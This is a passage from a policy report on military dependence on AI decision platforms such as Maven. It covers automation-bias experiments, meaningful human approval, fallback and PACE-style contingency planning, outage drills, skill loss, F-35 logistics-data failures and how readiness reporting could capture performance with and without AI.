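Replacing American platforms would take years, and allies that left Maven would find it harder to share a map or a target list with US forces. It would be cheaper to keep renting the platform while owning the data, the interfaces and a simple national tool for the functions that can't wait. Toh and Mullins similarly recommend that the US government rebuild its ability to run the data systems behind military AI and accept the initial cost, while still buying commercial technology. An ally's contract should also specify who chooses the models, how much notice a change requires, and how quickly the supplier must hand over the ally's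 data in a usable format.

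## Prepare people to catch errors and work without the AI

Most of the safeguards described so far depend on people. An analyst has to notice when a recommendation is wrong, and a staff that loses its AI has to carry on with maps, radios and its own judgement. Experiments suggest that people often miss a machine's mistakes, and that skills fade when people stop using them.

### How often people follow wrong advice

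Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. It causes errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice even when it is right.

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short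 introductory course might therefore make staff trust AI more at first, before they learn enough to be careful with it.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

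The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The gap in automation bias remained after the adjustment for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it. West Point's training may explain the rest, but the experiment didn't test that. The cadets were volunteers who had not yet served as officers, and they judged one aircraft at a time. A tired analyst with hundreds of detections to review could do much worse.

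Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. The public hardly reacted to this difference. A headquarters could therefore show next to each recommendation whether anyone has tested the model in the current conditions.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this probably overstates algorithm aversion. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, about 524 trials should have included AI advice. The published table contains 516, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. In those trials, a cadet who kept a correct answer would have counted as rejecting the advice. Distrust can still be deadly, and Kahn and colleagues cite the cruiser USS Vincennes,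 whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification.

Experienced professionals can be misled more often than the cadets were. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions from a supposed AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

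The difference may be because the radiologists saw the suggestion while forming their opinion, whereas the cadets had to commit to an answer first. This is only a guess, since the tasks differed in many other ways, but a headquarters can easily act on it. For a sample of targets each day, the software can hide its label until the analyst has entered their own.

Kahn and colleagues could not measure errors of omission, but Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999) measured them in a flight-simulator experiment with students. Students with a monitoring aid noticed 59 per cent of the events that the aid failed to flag, while students without an aid noticed 97 per cent of them.

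A more accurate AI can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more such errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Rare errors are also hard to spot. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. *From Reliability to Fit*, published by the US Army War College, adds that attention may wane when people only monitor displays.

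### When approval is a real check

Human approval adds little safety if the approver has no way to find the AI's errors. The approver needs enough time to check the output, information that doesn't come from the AI, and the authority to refuse.

At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human-rights groups, research institutes and a university. None came from the Pentagon or an AI company, so the hearing covered the case against current practice but included no official reply.

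One of the five came from Human Rights Watch, which had set out its legal argument in June. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), it argues that a military that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets can't use the lack of time to excuse skipping precautions.

Requiring a human decision may not ensure meaningful oversight, because an officer could meet the requirement by clicking "approve" every few seconds. Some politicians favour such a requirement. Vice President Vance said that decisions over life and death "must be made by humans and not machines". Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes his speech in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) and asks Congress to write the principle into the annual defence act. Richard and colleagues warn against assuming oversight merely because an operator is present. They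 left how to prove that people can supervise an agent to later research, because it requires experiments with people as well as software tests.

Approvers run out of time when the software proposes targets faster than they can check them, as in the earlier example of 5,000 records. The commander can add reviewers, limit how many targets the software proposes per hour, or decide openly which targets will get a shorter check.

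Giving reviewers the information they need is harder. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe cognitive offloading, in which operators gradually hand their reasoning over to the system. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* points out that the same systems that reduce mental workload encourage this offloading. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary can check whether it is consistent, but not whether it is true. The screen should therefore also offer the original image or report and, for serious decisions, at least one source that the AI didn't use.

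Reviewers with the authority to refuse a target will stop using it if they have to justify every refusal to an impatient commander while approvals need no explanation. Offering "not enough information" as a normal answer helps, as does treating a target as refused if nobody decides in time. At Minab, senior commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings in the planning software, so someone outside the planning staff should be able to see who overruled a refusal. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets. That officer would have a reason to insist on more time, but would only take the blame without the power to delay a strike.

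Checking everything fully would cancel much of the speed that AI provides. Staff can keep most of that speed by fully checking decisions that could kill civilians or friendly troops and checking only a sample of the rest.

Staff can test how well reviewers catch errors by planting some. Airports already do this with software that adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. A targeting cell should plant errors in a training copy, because a planted target that someone forgot to remove could lead to a strike. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 80 per cent, with a plausible range of 66 to 90 per cent. Planting errors also means reviewers see errors more often, which should help them stay alert.

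### Resilience engineering as a list of staff tasks

Resilience engineering is the study and design of systems and organisations that keep working through surprises, not only through foreseen faults. The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel described four abilities that such organisations need in *Resilience Engineering in Practice* (2011). In a headquarters they could become regular tasks:

| Ability | Staff task |
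|---|---|
| Anticipate | Each month, pick one item from the dependency map and write down what the cell would do in its first hour without it |
| Monitor | On every shift, compare some AI outputs with outside evidence and check the age of the data |
| Respond | Keep offline data, call signs and instructions at each desk, and name who may order the switch |
| Learn | After each outage or drill, change the plan and test the change in the next drill |

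These tasks prepare a cell for problems that somebody has anticipated. *The Theory of Graceful Extensibility* (2018), by David Woods, deals with surprises. Graceful extensibility is a system's ability to extend its capacity when a surprise pushes it past its limits. A brittle organisation works well up to its limit and then fails suddenly. A more extensible one notices that it is running out of people or time and gets help before it reaches what Woods calls saturation, when it has no capacity left to respond.

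A cell can turn this into a rule. For example, if an urgent request has waited 30 minutes, the watch officer asks a neighbouring headquarters for four people, under an agreement the two commanders made beforehand. The helpers should come from a unit that doesn't depend on the same AI, because otherwise both units will need help at the same time. Resilience engineering rests largely on case studies, so commanders can't use it to estimate how much less often a cell would fail. It is more useful as a source of questions for a drill.

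### Build the fallback mode before it is needed

A fallback mode is a planned, reduced way of working when the AI or its data, network or supplier is lost. Suppose a cell of 20 people handles 100 decisions a day with AI and 40 without it. In an outage, the cell must drop, delay or delegate the other 60.

The commander first chooses which decisions the cell will keep making:

| Type of decision | Number a day | During the outage |
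|---|---|---|
| Urgent, and only this cell can make it | 30 | The cell makes it |
| Important the same day | 10 | The cell makes it |
| Can wait several days | 25 | Delayed |
| A subordinate unit can make it under agreed rules | 20 | Delegated |
| Useful but not necessary | 15 | Dropped |

The staff have to agree on the ranking before the outage. If they spend the first three hours arguing about it, 12 or 13 new requests will arrive in that time, about four of them urgent. Subordinate units also need to know the rules for the decisions they will take over and have the people to make them. If these units use the same AI, they may be unable to take on 20 more decisions.

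Staff also need a rule for when to switch to working without the AI. For an outage, the rule can be a time limit, such as 30 minutes without service, so that nobody waits all day for a repair that keeps being delayed. The watch officer should be allowed to order the switch without asking a general.

Wrong data need a different trigger, because the service keeps running. Each day the cell could check one key fact behind each of 20 randomly chosen recommendations. Suppose 2 per cent are normally wrong, and corrupted data raise this to 15 per cent. If the cell switches whenever it finds at least two errors, it has an 82 per cent chance of detecting the corruption on the first day, but also a false alarm about every 17 days. Waiting for a third error reduces false alarms to about one every 140 days, but lowers the chance of detection on the first day to 60 per cent. If each check takes 20 minutes,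 the checks use less than seven of the cell's 240 daily working hours, assuming 12-hour shifts. After two errors, the cell could pause the affected function and check more recommendations, then switch completely only if it finds a third error.

The cell also needs a recent copy of its data that it can open offline. The copy should include the ranking, maps, unit positions, no-strike lists and contact details, each with a date. Some items go out of date within hours, so the people using the copy must know which ones to confirm by radio. The cell should keep several older copies too, as with restore points for models.

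The commander then assigns people to jobs. The figure of 40 decisions a day assumes that all 20 people can work without the AI and make two decisions each. If only 12 have practised, the cell will make 24 a day, six too few to cover the urgent ones. The duty list should therefore show which jobs each person can do by hand, and each shift should include enough people who can do them.

The plan also has to cover the return to using the AI. Someone must confirm that the AI works and its data are correct, and enter the decisions made during the outage, or the software will plan with stock and targets that no longer exist. After a three-day outage, 75 delayed decisions are waiting, and the 100 new ones each day fill the cell's whole capacity, so returning to normal on the first morning would leave the backlog in place. If the cell keeps delegating 20 decisions and dropping 15 a day, it can clear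 the backlog in a little over two days.

### PACE plans and cyber-resiliency guidance

US forces already plan for lost communications with a scheme called PACE, which stands for primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. It lists four ways to communicate in the order in which a unit will try them. Everyone learns the order, so two units that lose contact will both move to the same radio. A cell can extend the idea from communications to decisions:

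| Level | How the cell works | When it uses this level |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | AI platform over satellite | Normally |
| Alternate | Same platform over cable | After ten minutes without a satellite link |
| Contingency | Offline data, a small local model and radio | After 30 minutes without the platform, or when staff distrust its data |
| Emergency | Paper maps, voice and orders agreed beforehand | When computers or power fail |

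The four levels should have as little in common as possible. In this plan, the alternate level protects only against the loss of the satellite link, because it uses the same platform as the primary level. A cell that suspects false data must therefore skip the alternate level and use the contingency level. If the whole cell works in one building, a single missile could disable all four levels, so the plan should also name another unit to take over.

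NIST's guidance *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021) covers more than communications. It recommends designing systems to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks, and assuming that an attacker may already be inside. Its techniques include redundancy, which a PACE plan provides, and "substantiated integrity", which means checking that critical data and software haven't been corrupted. A PACE plan includes such a check only if someone adds one, as in the contingency row here. The guidance is mainly for engineers, so a staff still has to decide who will do the checks, including overnight.

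### Rehearse the outage and the silent error

The US Navy has already had to restore a skill it had stopped teaching. In the late 1990s, the Naval Academy dropped its detailed course in celestial navigation, which finds a ship's position from the sun and stars, because satellite navigation was so much better. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly out of concern about cyberattacks, but with only a few hours of lessons. A good navigator with a sextant can usually fix a ship's position to within a mile or two, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a harbour in fog. A fallback can therefore be useful without matching what it replaces, but learning to use this one well takes more than a few hours of lessons.

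Exercises that take away computer networks have been less realistic. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* covers 49 assessments from fiscal 2022. A decade earlier, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered realistic conditions in all major exercises so that forces would learn to operate with damaged networks. Most exercises included some simulated attacks by 2022, and in at least two headquarters the attackers couldn't get through the network's defences. But the organisers "seldom permitted" effects that would put real stress on leaders and operators, because other training goals had priority. DOT&E therefore had little data on whether forces could continue their missions under an advanced cyberattack.

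The office recommended a "fight-through objective" for every major exercise, requiring participants to continue the mission during the attack. Its findings are four years old and predate most of Maven's growth. There seems to be no public account of a large exercise in which a headquarters had to work without Maven or with a deliberately corrupted version of it, though classified exercises may have done this.

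Organisers have understandable reasons to avoid practising without the AI. An exercise costs millions of dollars, and hundreds of people may lose a day of other training while one cell struggles with paper maps. Under the January strategy, exercises without meaningful use of AI also face a funding review. A unit can meet that requirement and still practise without the AI by using it for the first three days of an exercise and losing it on the fourth.

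Drills that take the AI away should sometimes come without warning. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, put 18 airline pilots through emergencies in a simulator. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came as they had in training, but more slowly and less often correctly when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. A cell that practises its fallback only at scheduled times may likewise be less prepared for an unexpected failure. New teams should still begin with announced drills, because people who don't yet know the procedure learn little from a surprise.

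An announced outage is also easier to handle because everyone knows the AI has gone and they only have to work without it. With a silent error, they must first notice it, then agree that the system is wrong, and then find the decisions it has already affected. To rehearse this, a controller could move five vehicles by two kilometres on a training copy of the map without telling the cell, then record how long the cell took to notice and what it did in the meantime.

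If the cell from the earlier example noticed the error after ten hours, it would have made about 42 decisions. Rechecking them all at 20 minutes each would take 14 working hours. A log that shows which data each decision used would shorten the search for affected decisions, so the drill tests the log as well.

Silent errors are hard to rehearse realistically. Staff who know that an exercise contains a planted error will look harder than on a normal day, while those who don't know may blame the exercise software for anything odd and carry on. Frequent planted errors could also teach people to distrust a system that usually works. The controller can limit these problems by spreading a few errors over a long exercise and including days with none. Even so, staff will probably do better in the exercise than in a real crisis, when nobody knows whether there is an error to find.

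### Skill loss and the cost of training twice

Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeatedly deferring to AI may erode operators' ability to assess complex situations themselves. They cite no measurements from military staffs, so the best evidence comes from other professions.

*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. It compares only examinations that doctors did without the AI. In the three months before the centres introduced the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients.

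The doctors were experienced, and the drop came within months. But the study was not a randomised trial, so different patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. The estimated drop also has a wide range, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A small aviation study suggests that manual skills last longer than thinking skills when people rely on automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Staff work in a headquarters consists mostly of this kind of thinking,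 so an officer who still knows how to plot a grid reference may have forgotten how to judge which of two conflicting reports to believe.

A sudden handover from automation to people adds confusion. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled. Less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, the aircraft hit the water, killing all 228 people on board. The French investigators found that the pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. A military staff usually has more than four minutes to work out what has gone wrong, unless it is directing air defence.

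The main objection to keeping old skills is that people must be trained twice. One practice day a month takes more than 5 per cent of a 220-day working year, and staff could spend that time learning to use the AI better. The illustrative cell would also lose 60 decisions on each practice day held during real operations, or 720 a year. If practice raises the cell's output during an outage from 24 decisions a day to 40, it gains 16 decisions per outage day. By that count, practice would make up for the lost decisions only if the AI were down for at least 45 days a year.

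But the count gives every decision equal weight. Without practice, the cell would miss six urgent decisions each day of an outage, and one of those could matter more than dozens of routine ones. Practice also does much less harm in quiet periods, when most of the 60 decisions can wait. The objection is therefore a strong argument against maintaining every old skill, but a weak one against practising the urgent decisions.

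Practicing during normal work is cheaper than running separate courses. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often during normal flights when the workload is low. Similarly, on quiet shifts, each officer in a targeting or supply cell could make one type of urgent decision from the original reports and then compare the result with the AI's.

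## Measure readiness with and without the AI

A staff that practises without its AI learns how much work it can still do, but the standard US readiness grades don't include this. Readiness is the ability of forces to carry out their assigned missions when called on. US units grade themselves from 1 (best) to 4 in four areas: people, equipment and supplies on hand, equipment condition, and training. The overall grade is normally the lowest of the four, although commanders can change it if they give a reason.

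Even these familiar measures are often based on weak data. In *Military Readiness*, Maurer (2026) testified to a Senate subcommittee for the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that 25 of 27 Army and Air Force aircraft types missed their availability goals in fiscal 2024, 19 of them by more than ten percentage points. The Navy didn't track how many of the sailors assigned to a ship were unavailable for duty. The Air Force mainly uses revised completion dates to judge whether its repair depots finish on time, which can hide delays.

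The grades also leave out most of what an AI-dependent unit needs. A targeting cell with all its people, working computers and completed training courses could earn the top grade even if its target records were ten years old and its vision model had never processed an image of snow. Training standards may include work with damaged communications, but a single training grade doesn't show whether the night shift has ever worked without Maven.

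### A readiness scale for AI systems

The Pentagon grades new technology on a nine-step scale, from basic principles (1) to a system proven in operation (9). Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that an AI system can reach level 7, a prototype in an operational setting, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose five additional criteria:

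| Criterion | What assessors would look for |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Outputs that stay within the commander's intent, the law and the rules of engagement |
| Justified confidence | Good results in many scenarios, including stress tests and work with human operators |
| Governance | Clear responsibility, version control, monitoring and a way to switch the system off |
| Data readiness | Training and test data that match the mission, and a supply of new data |
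| Human readiness | Users who know the system's limits, and procedures for using it |

A system would have to meet a minimum standard on every criterion. This is better than averaging the scores, because well-trained users can't make up for a model that fails in fog. Browne and Bailey also want an independent team to do the assessment, since developers tend to be optimistic. But they set no numerical thresholds and don't test the scheme on a real system. They admit that governance checks can turn into box-ticking and that human readiness is partly a matter of judgement.

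The scheme also rates a system before armed forces adopt it, whereas a readiness report rates a unit. A model with excellent training data can still read an outdated target database. The governance criterion covers whether a fallback exists, but two units with the same approved system may differ greatly in how well they can use that fallback. The scheme is therefore most useful for deciding whether to issue a system.

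Its results could still feed into a unit's report. Browne and Bailey give the example of a drone's vision model trained only on summer images, which would get a low data rating for winter. If a unit with that model were ordered north in January, its readiness would fall immediately, even though nothing in the unit had changed.

### How parts records grounded working jets

The F-35 fighter is the best-documented case of military readiness depending on one logistics system. Its Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), built by Lockheed Martin, handles maintenance, spare parts and mission planning. ALIS isn't AI in today's sense, but many of its problems came from bad records, and an AI tool that used those records would have the same problems.

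Data from each F-35 squadron's server pass through a national server to one central computer, which Lockheed owns. According to Defense Daily's *Dual Reports Critical of F-35 Modernization Management Logistics System Development*, GAO warned early on that neither the entry point nor the main operating system had a backup, and that losing either could take the whole fleet offline.

Many F-35 parts have an electronic record of their history and remaining life. If a record is missing or wrong, ALIS marks the aircraft as unfit to fly, even when mechanics know the part is sound. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) describes this problem at all five F-35 sites auditors visited. One site had up to 400 such problems a week in 2019. Mechanics didn't trust ALIS, so they kept their own spreadsheets, which took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year at one site.

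The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of F-35 Ready-For-Issue Spare Parts and Sustainment Performance Incentive Fees* (2019) found that 213 of the 263 parts (81 per cent) delivered to Luke Air Force Base in June 2018 had no records. The share was 80 per cent at Hill Air Force Base that September and 44 per cent at a Marine Corps base a year earlier. The Pentagon's contract managers estimated that the problem had cost up to $303 million in labour since 2015.

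Three sites gave GAO figures for the time their jets spent grounded because of problems with ALIS, most of them involving parts records:

| Site | Period | Hours grounded | Share of possible flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | October 2018 to September 2019 | 16,221 | 2% |
| Second | Fiscal 2018 | 3,246 | 0.5% |
| Third | October 2018 to September 2019 | 9,262 | 9% |

If "possible flight hours" means every hour of the year, the third site had only about a dozen jets, so its 9 per cent is weak evidence about the fleet. In the year to September 2019, F-35s could fly and perform at least one mission 59.5 per cent of the time, against a minimum target of 75 per cent. Bad records probably explain only a small part of that gap. The exact share is unknown because the fleet's statistics listed groundings caused by ALIS as supply or maintenance problems.

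The counts also leave out jets that flew despite an ALIS warning. On 16 July 2018, 20 of the 22 jets in one unit at Luke had parts with missing or faulty records. Under the programme's rules they should have stayed on the ground, but the unit reported all 20 as available. Bad data therefore distorted the reports in both directions, since some sound jets appeared broken and some jets that should have been grounded appeared available.

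The unit may well have been right that its jets were safe. But mechanics at Luke used a whiteboard to track the flying hours of one safety-critical part, a survival kit in the pilot's seat, and a mistake there could leave a worn-out part in use. Users also told GAO that people who keep dismissing false alerts may eventually dismiss a real one.

The National Interest's *Why the F-35 Isn't Ready for War* reports programme officials' claim that an F-35 could fly for at least 30 days without connecting to ALIS. GAO recommended in 2018 that the Pentagon test this, but by December 2019 the Pentagon still had not determined how long the aircraft could safely fly without a connection.

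### From ALIS to ODIN

In January 2020 the Pentagon began replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), which has smaller and faster hardware. The F-35 Joint Program Office installed the first 14 sets of ODIN hardware between July 2021 and January 2022. The replacement was still under way in February 2026, when Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35* (2026) reported a further $47.6 million order.

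DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* report for fiscal 2025 recommends correcting security flaws in ALIS before moving its software to ODIN, which could otherwise inherit them. Testers ran only three of the nine cybersecurity tests planned for that year, mainly because their team had lost staff.

The test office also found a gap in the reliability data. Pilots sometimes have to restart a jet's mission systems in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. ALIS can't log these restarts automatically, and pilots underreport them, so the jets look more reliable than they are. The office wants ODIN to record them.

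In 2014, GAO first asked for measures of the logistics system's performance. In April 2026, the Pentagon provided documents showing that it had set such measures for ODIN and had a process for tracking ODIN's effect on the fleet. GAO accepted this as meeting its recommendation, but no results from this tracking seem to be public yet.

Meanwhile, the fleet's readiness has worsened. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time when US F-35s could perform at least one mission fell from 67 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 44 per cent in fiscal 2025, and the share when they could perform all their missions fell from 38 to 25 per cent. The main causes were shortages of spare parts, slow repairs, corrosion, and new jets that arrived unfit for missions because their software was late. These problems would have grounded many jets even with a perfect logistics system.

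The recovery plan includes $7.3 billion for parts and repair materials through fiscal 2031, but the Pentagon has no complete record of how many F-35 parts it has bought or where they all are. It could therefore buy parts it already owns while jets wait for different parts.

### What predictive maintenance has achieved

Predictive maintenance means replacing a part when data suggest it will soon fail, rather than after it fails or on a fixed schedule. The Air Force's estimate of the hours its PANDA tool saves comes from the programme itself, and no one has published a comparison with similar aircraft maintained without the tool. In December 2022, GAO found that the services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance and did not consistently track its results. The F-35 programme office found that mechanics reordered parts only after they ran out, although the mechanics had data that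 could have predicted the best time to order.

A forecast can save time but worsen a shortage. Suppose 20 of a fleet's 1,000 fuel pumps will fail next month. Each unexpected failure grounds a jet for three days, while a planned replacement takes half a day. A model flags 40 pumps, including 15 of the 20 that would fail.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected failures | 20 | 5 |
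| Planned replacements | 0 | 40 |
| Days lost | 60 | 35 |
| New pumps used | 20 | 45 |

The model saves 25 days but uses 25 extra pumps. If each extra pump makes another jet wait one day for a pump, the saving disappears. A service should count the parts used and the false alarms as well as the failures avoided. It should also compare squadrons that use the model with similar squadrons that don't yet have it.

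Forecasts don't help if nobody is allowed to do the repair. Maurer testified that deployed F-35 squadrons lack some of the technical data they need to fix jets themselves. The law gives the Pentagon unlimited rights to certain data for operation and maintenance, but not to detailed manufacturing data. MeriTalk reports that none of five weapon programmes GAO reviewed had fully met the Pentagon's rules for planning such rights, which can leave the military dependent on one company for repairs. Buying the rights later is expensive, and companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their designs. But when a unit is cut off from its contractor, a missing repair manual can ground a jet, just as a missing part can.

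Maurer added that Pacific commands had not made sure that exercises and wargames include repair among their objectives. Commanders therefore have little evidence of how many jets they could keep flying under attack.

### When one error affects both the force and the report

The Pentagon now also uses AI to decide what would improve readiness. *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) describes Monument, a tool that identifies what is limiting a weapon system's readiness. Officials want to use it to predict how much readiness will rise, and how soon, if they buy five particular parts. Maven is also due to take in readiness and supply-chain data. If the same records guide repairs and feed the readiness report, an error in them can weaken the force and also keep the report from showing it.

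Suppose a squadron of 24 jets has two spare fuel pumps, but the ledger lists 12. The forecast correctly predicts six failures this month, and the software orders no pumps because 12 is more than six. The readiness report shows enough pumps, and if a funding tool reads the same ledger, it directs money elsewhere. The first two repairs use up the spares, and four more jets, a sixth of the squadron, are left waiting for pumps.

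In peacetime, those four grounded jets would soon reveal the mistake. A mistake about missiles is more dangerous because units fire few of them before a war. If a ledger lists 200 interceptors and the depot holds 150, every forecast and report could agree with the ledger for years.

Shared data also have advantages. Patrick Kelleher, the Pentagon official responsible for materiel readiness, says that separate efforts by each service contributed to the maintenance backlog, because many of the problems affect more than one service. There seems to be no public case in which Monument or Maven hid a shortage. The remedy is to keep the shared data and have someone regularly count a sample of what is on the shelf.

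### Why an average of 97 can mean 40

The illustrative cell that makes 100 decisions a day with AI and 40 without can be used to test a common way of reporting. If the AI is available for a share *a* of the time, the cell's average output is:

average = 100a + 40(1 − a)

At 95 per cent availability, the average is 97. No day actually produces 97, and on the day an enemy takes down the network the cell makes 40 decisions. Outages are also likeliest in war, because that is when an enemy has most reason to cause them. An availability of 95 per cent means about 18 days without AI a year, and it matters when those days fall:

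| Period | Days without AI | Average decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 18 of 365 | 97 |
| 30-day war, outages spread evenly over the year | 1.5 of 30 | 97 |
| 30-day war that contains all the outages | 18 of 30 | 64 |
| The day of the attack | 1 of 1 | 40 |

Relying on the average can also lead to the wrong investment. Suppose a second cell spends more time practising by hand and makes 90 decisions a day with AI and 70 without. Its yearly average is 89, so it looks worse than the first. In the war with 18 days of outages, it would average 78 a day, compared with 64 for the first cell. The second cell does better whenever the AI is available less than 75 per cent of the time.

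The cell may make fewer than 40 decisions. It makes only 24 if too few of its people have practised, and only 18 on the first day if it also loses six hours before the fallback works. If the data are wrong, the cell still makes 100 decisions but some are mistaken, so the report should count correct decisions.

### A form with five entries

A unit could add five entries to its current readiness report. A commander should not combine them into one score, because a good figure could hide a bad one.

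| Entry | How a unit could game it | Who should check, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Performance with AI | Choose easy tasks, or count outputs without checking them | Evaluators from another command bring their own tasks with known answers |
| Performance without AI | Use the best shift, or keep one connection open | The same evaluators choose the shift and disconnect the AI themselves |
| Time to switch | Start the clock when someone orders the switch, not when the AI fails | Network staff outside the unit record the time of the cut, and evaluators record the first correct decision |
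| Date of last rehearsal | Count a discussion around a table as a rehearsal | Exercise staff confirm the length, the shift and who took part |
| Age of key data | Update the date without looking at the evidence, or report an average that hides old records | Inspectors compare a random sample with the shelf or with new images |

A readiness report for a supply cell might record that the cell makes 100 correct decisions a day with AI and 24 without it, and that it needs six hours to switch to working without it. The report might also record that the cell last rehearsed the switch 14 months ago and that its oldest stock count is 90 days old. These figures could show a commander that another rehearsal should come before another software upgrade.

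The F-35 contracts show how adjustments that appear valid can still inflate a readiness figure. Between 2020 and 2023, Lockheed earned fees partly for the share of time that jets could perform all their missions. The company and the programme office adjusted that rate for events outside the company's control. In 19 of 39 periods, the adjustment moved Lockheed into a higher fee band. GAO estimates that the adjustments raised the fees from about $30 million to more than $55 million, although the reasons for them appeared valid under the contract. After lightning struck one jet in July 2018, Lockheed asked to be credited with 744 hours, every hour of a 31-day month. Each entry should therefore show the raw figure beside any adjusted one, with the reasons for the adjustment.

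Nobody should be the only judge of their own results. Lockheed collected and reported the availability hours that determined its fees. The 14 government representatives who were supposed to help oversee the contract told the DoD Inspector General they had provided no information on those hours. The same conflict of interest arises if Palantir measures Maven's performance, or if a commander's promotion depends on the unit's score.

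Outside checks need people, and the Pentagon's shrunken test office has few to spare, but sampling keeps the work manageable. If inspectors pick 60 stock records at random and all match what is on the shelf, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the records are wrong. Two people could probably do this in a day at one depot. The unit should also send the form by a route that doesn't depend on Maven, so that headquarters still has it when Maven fails.

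An enemy would like to know which units fall from 100 to 24 without the AI, so the completed forms must stay secret. Secrecy also makes the figures easier to game, which is a reason to give inspectors general and the congressional defence committees access to them. Commanders will still be tempted to inflate the figures if a low score brings only blame. A unit that scores low without AI should first get time to practise, and the score should count against its commander only if the unit doesn't use that time.

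## Judge how much confidence national leaders can place in the systems

A president or prime minister rarely reads individual units' readiness reports. Staff condense them into a briefing, from which the leader forms a belief about whether the country's forces, warning systems and networks will work in a crisis. Strategic confidence is this belief together with the leader's belief about the opponent's systems. It matters whether or not it is accurate, because leaders act on it when they decide whether to threaten, wait or attack, and they may learn the truth only after the fighting starts.

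Deterrence also depends on what the opponent believes. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes deterrence as making a would-be attacker believe that an attack will bring it more harm than benefit. A command network that would survive an attack does not deter an opponent who expects the network to collapse.

### When belief and fact differ

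A system can be sound or fragile, and its leaders can believe either. Each combination has a typical error:

| | Leaders believe the system is sound | Leaders believe the system is fragile |
|---|---|---|
| **It is sound** | They stop checking, and don't notice when a software update or a new contract makes it fragile | They back down needlessly, or strike early for fear of losing a system that would have survived |
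| **It is fragile** | They make threats their forces can't carry out, or act on a false warning | They hide the weakness instead of repairing it, or rush to act while the system still works |

The opponent's belief can be wrong too. An opponent who thinks a sound network is fragile may attack in the hope of a quick victory and get a long war. If the network is fragile but the opponent thinks it is sound, peace may last until the opponent finds out, and in the meantime the network's owners may take the peace as proof that it works.

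### Five reports from one database

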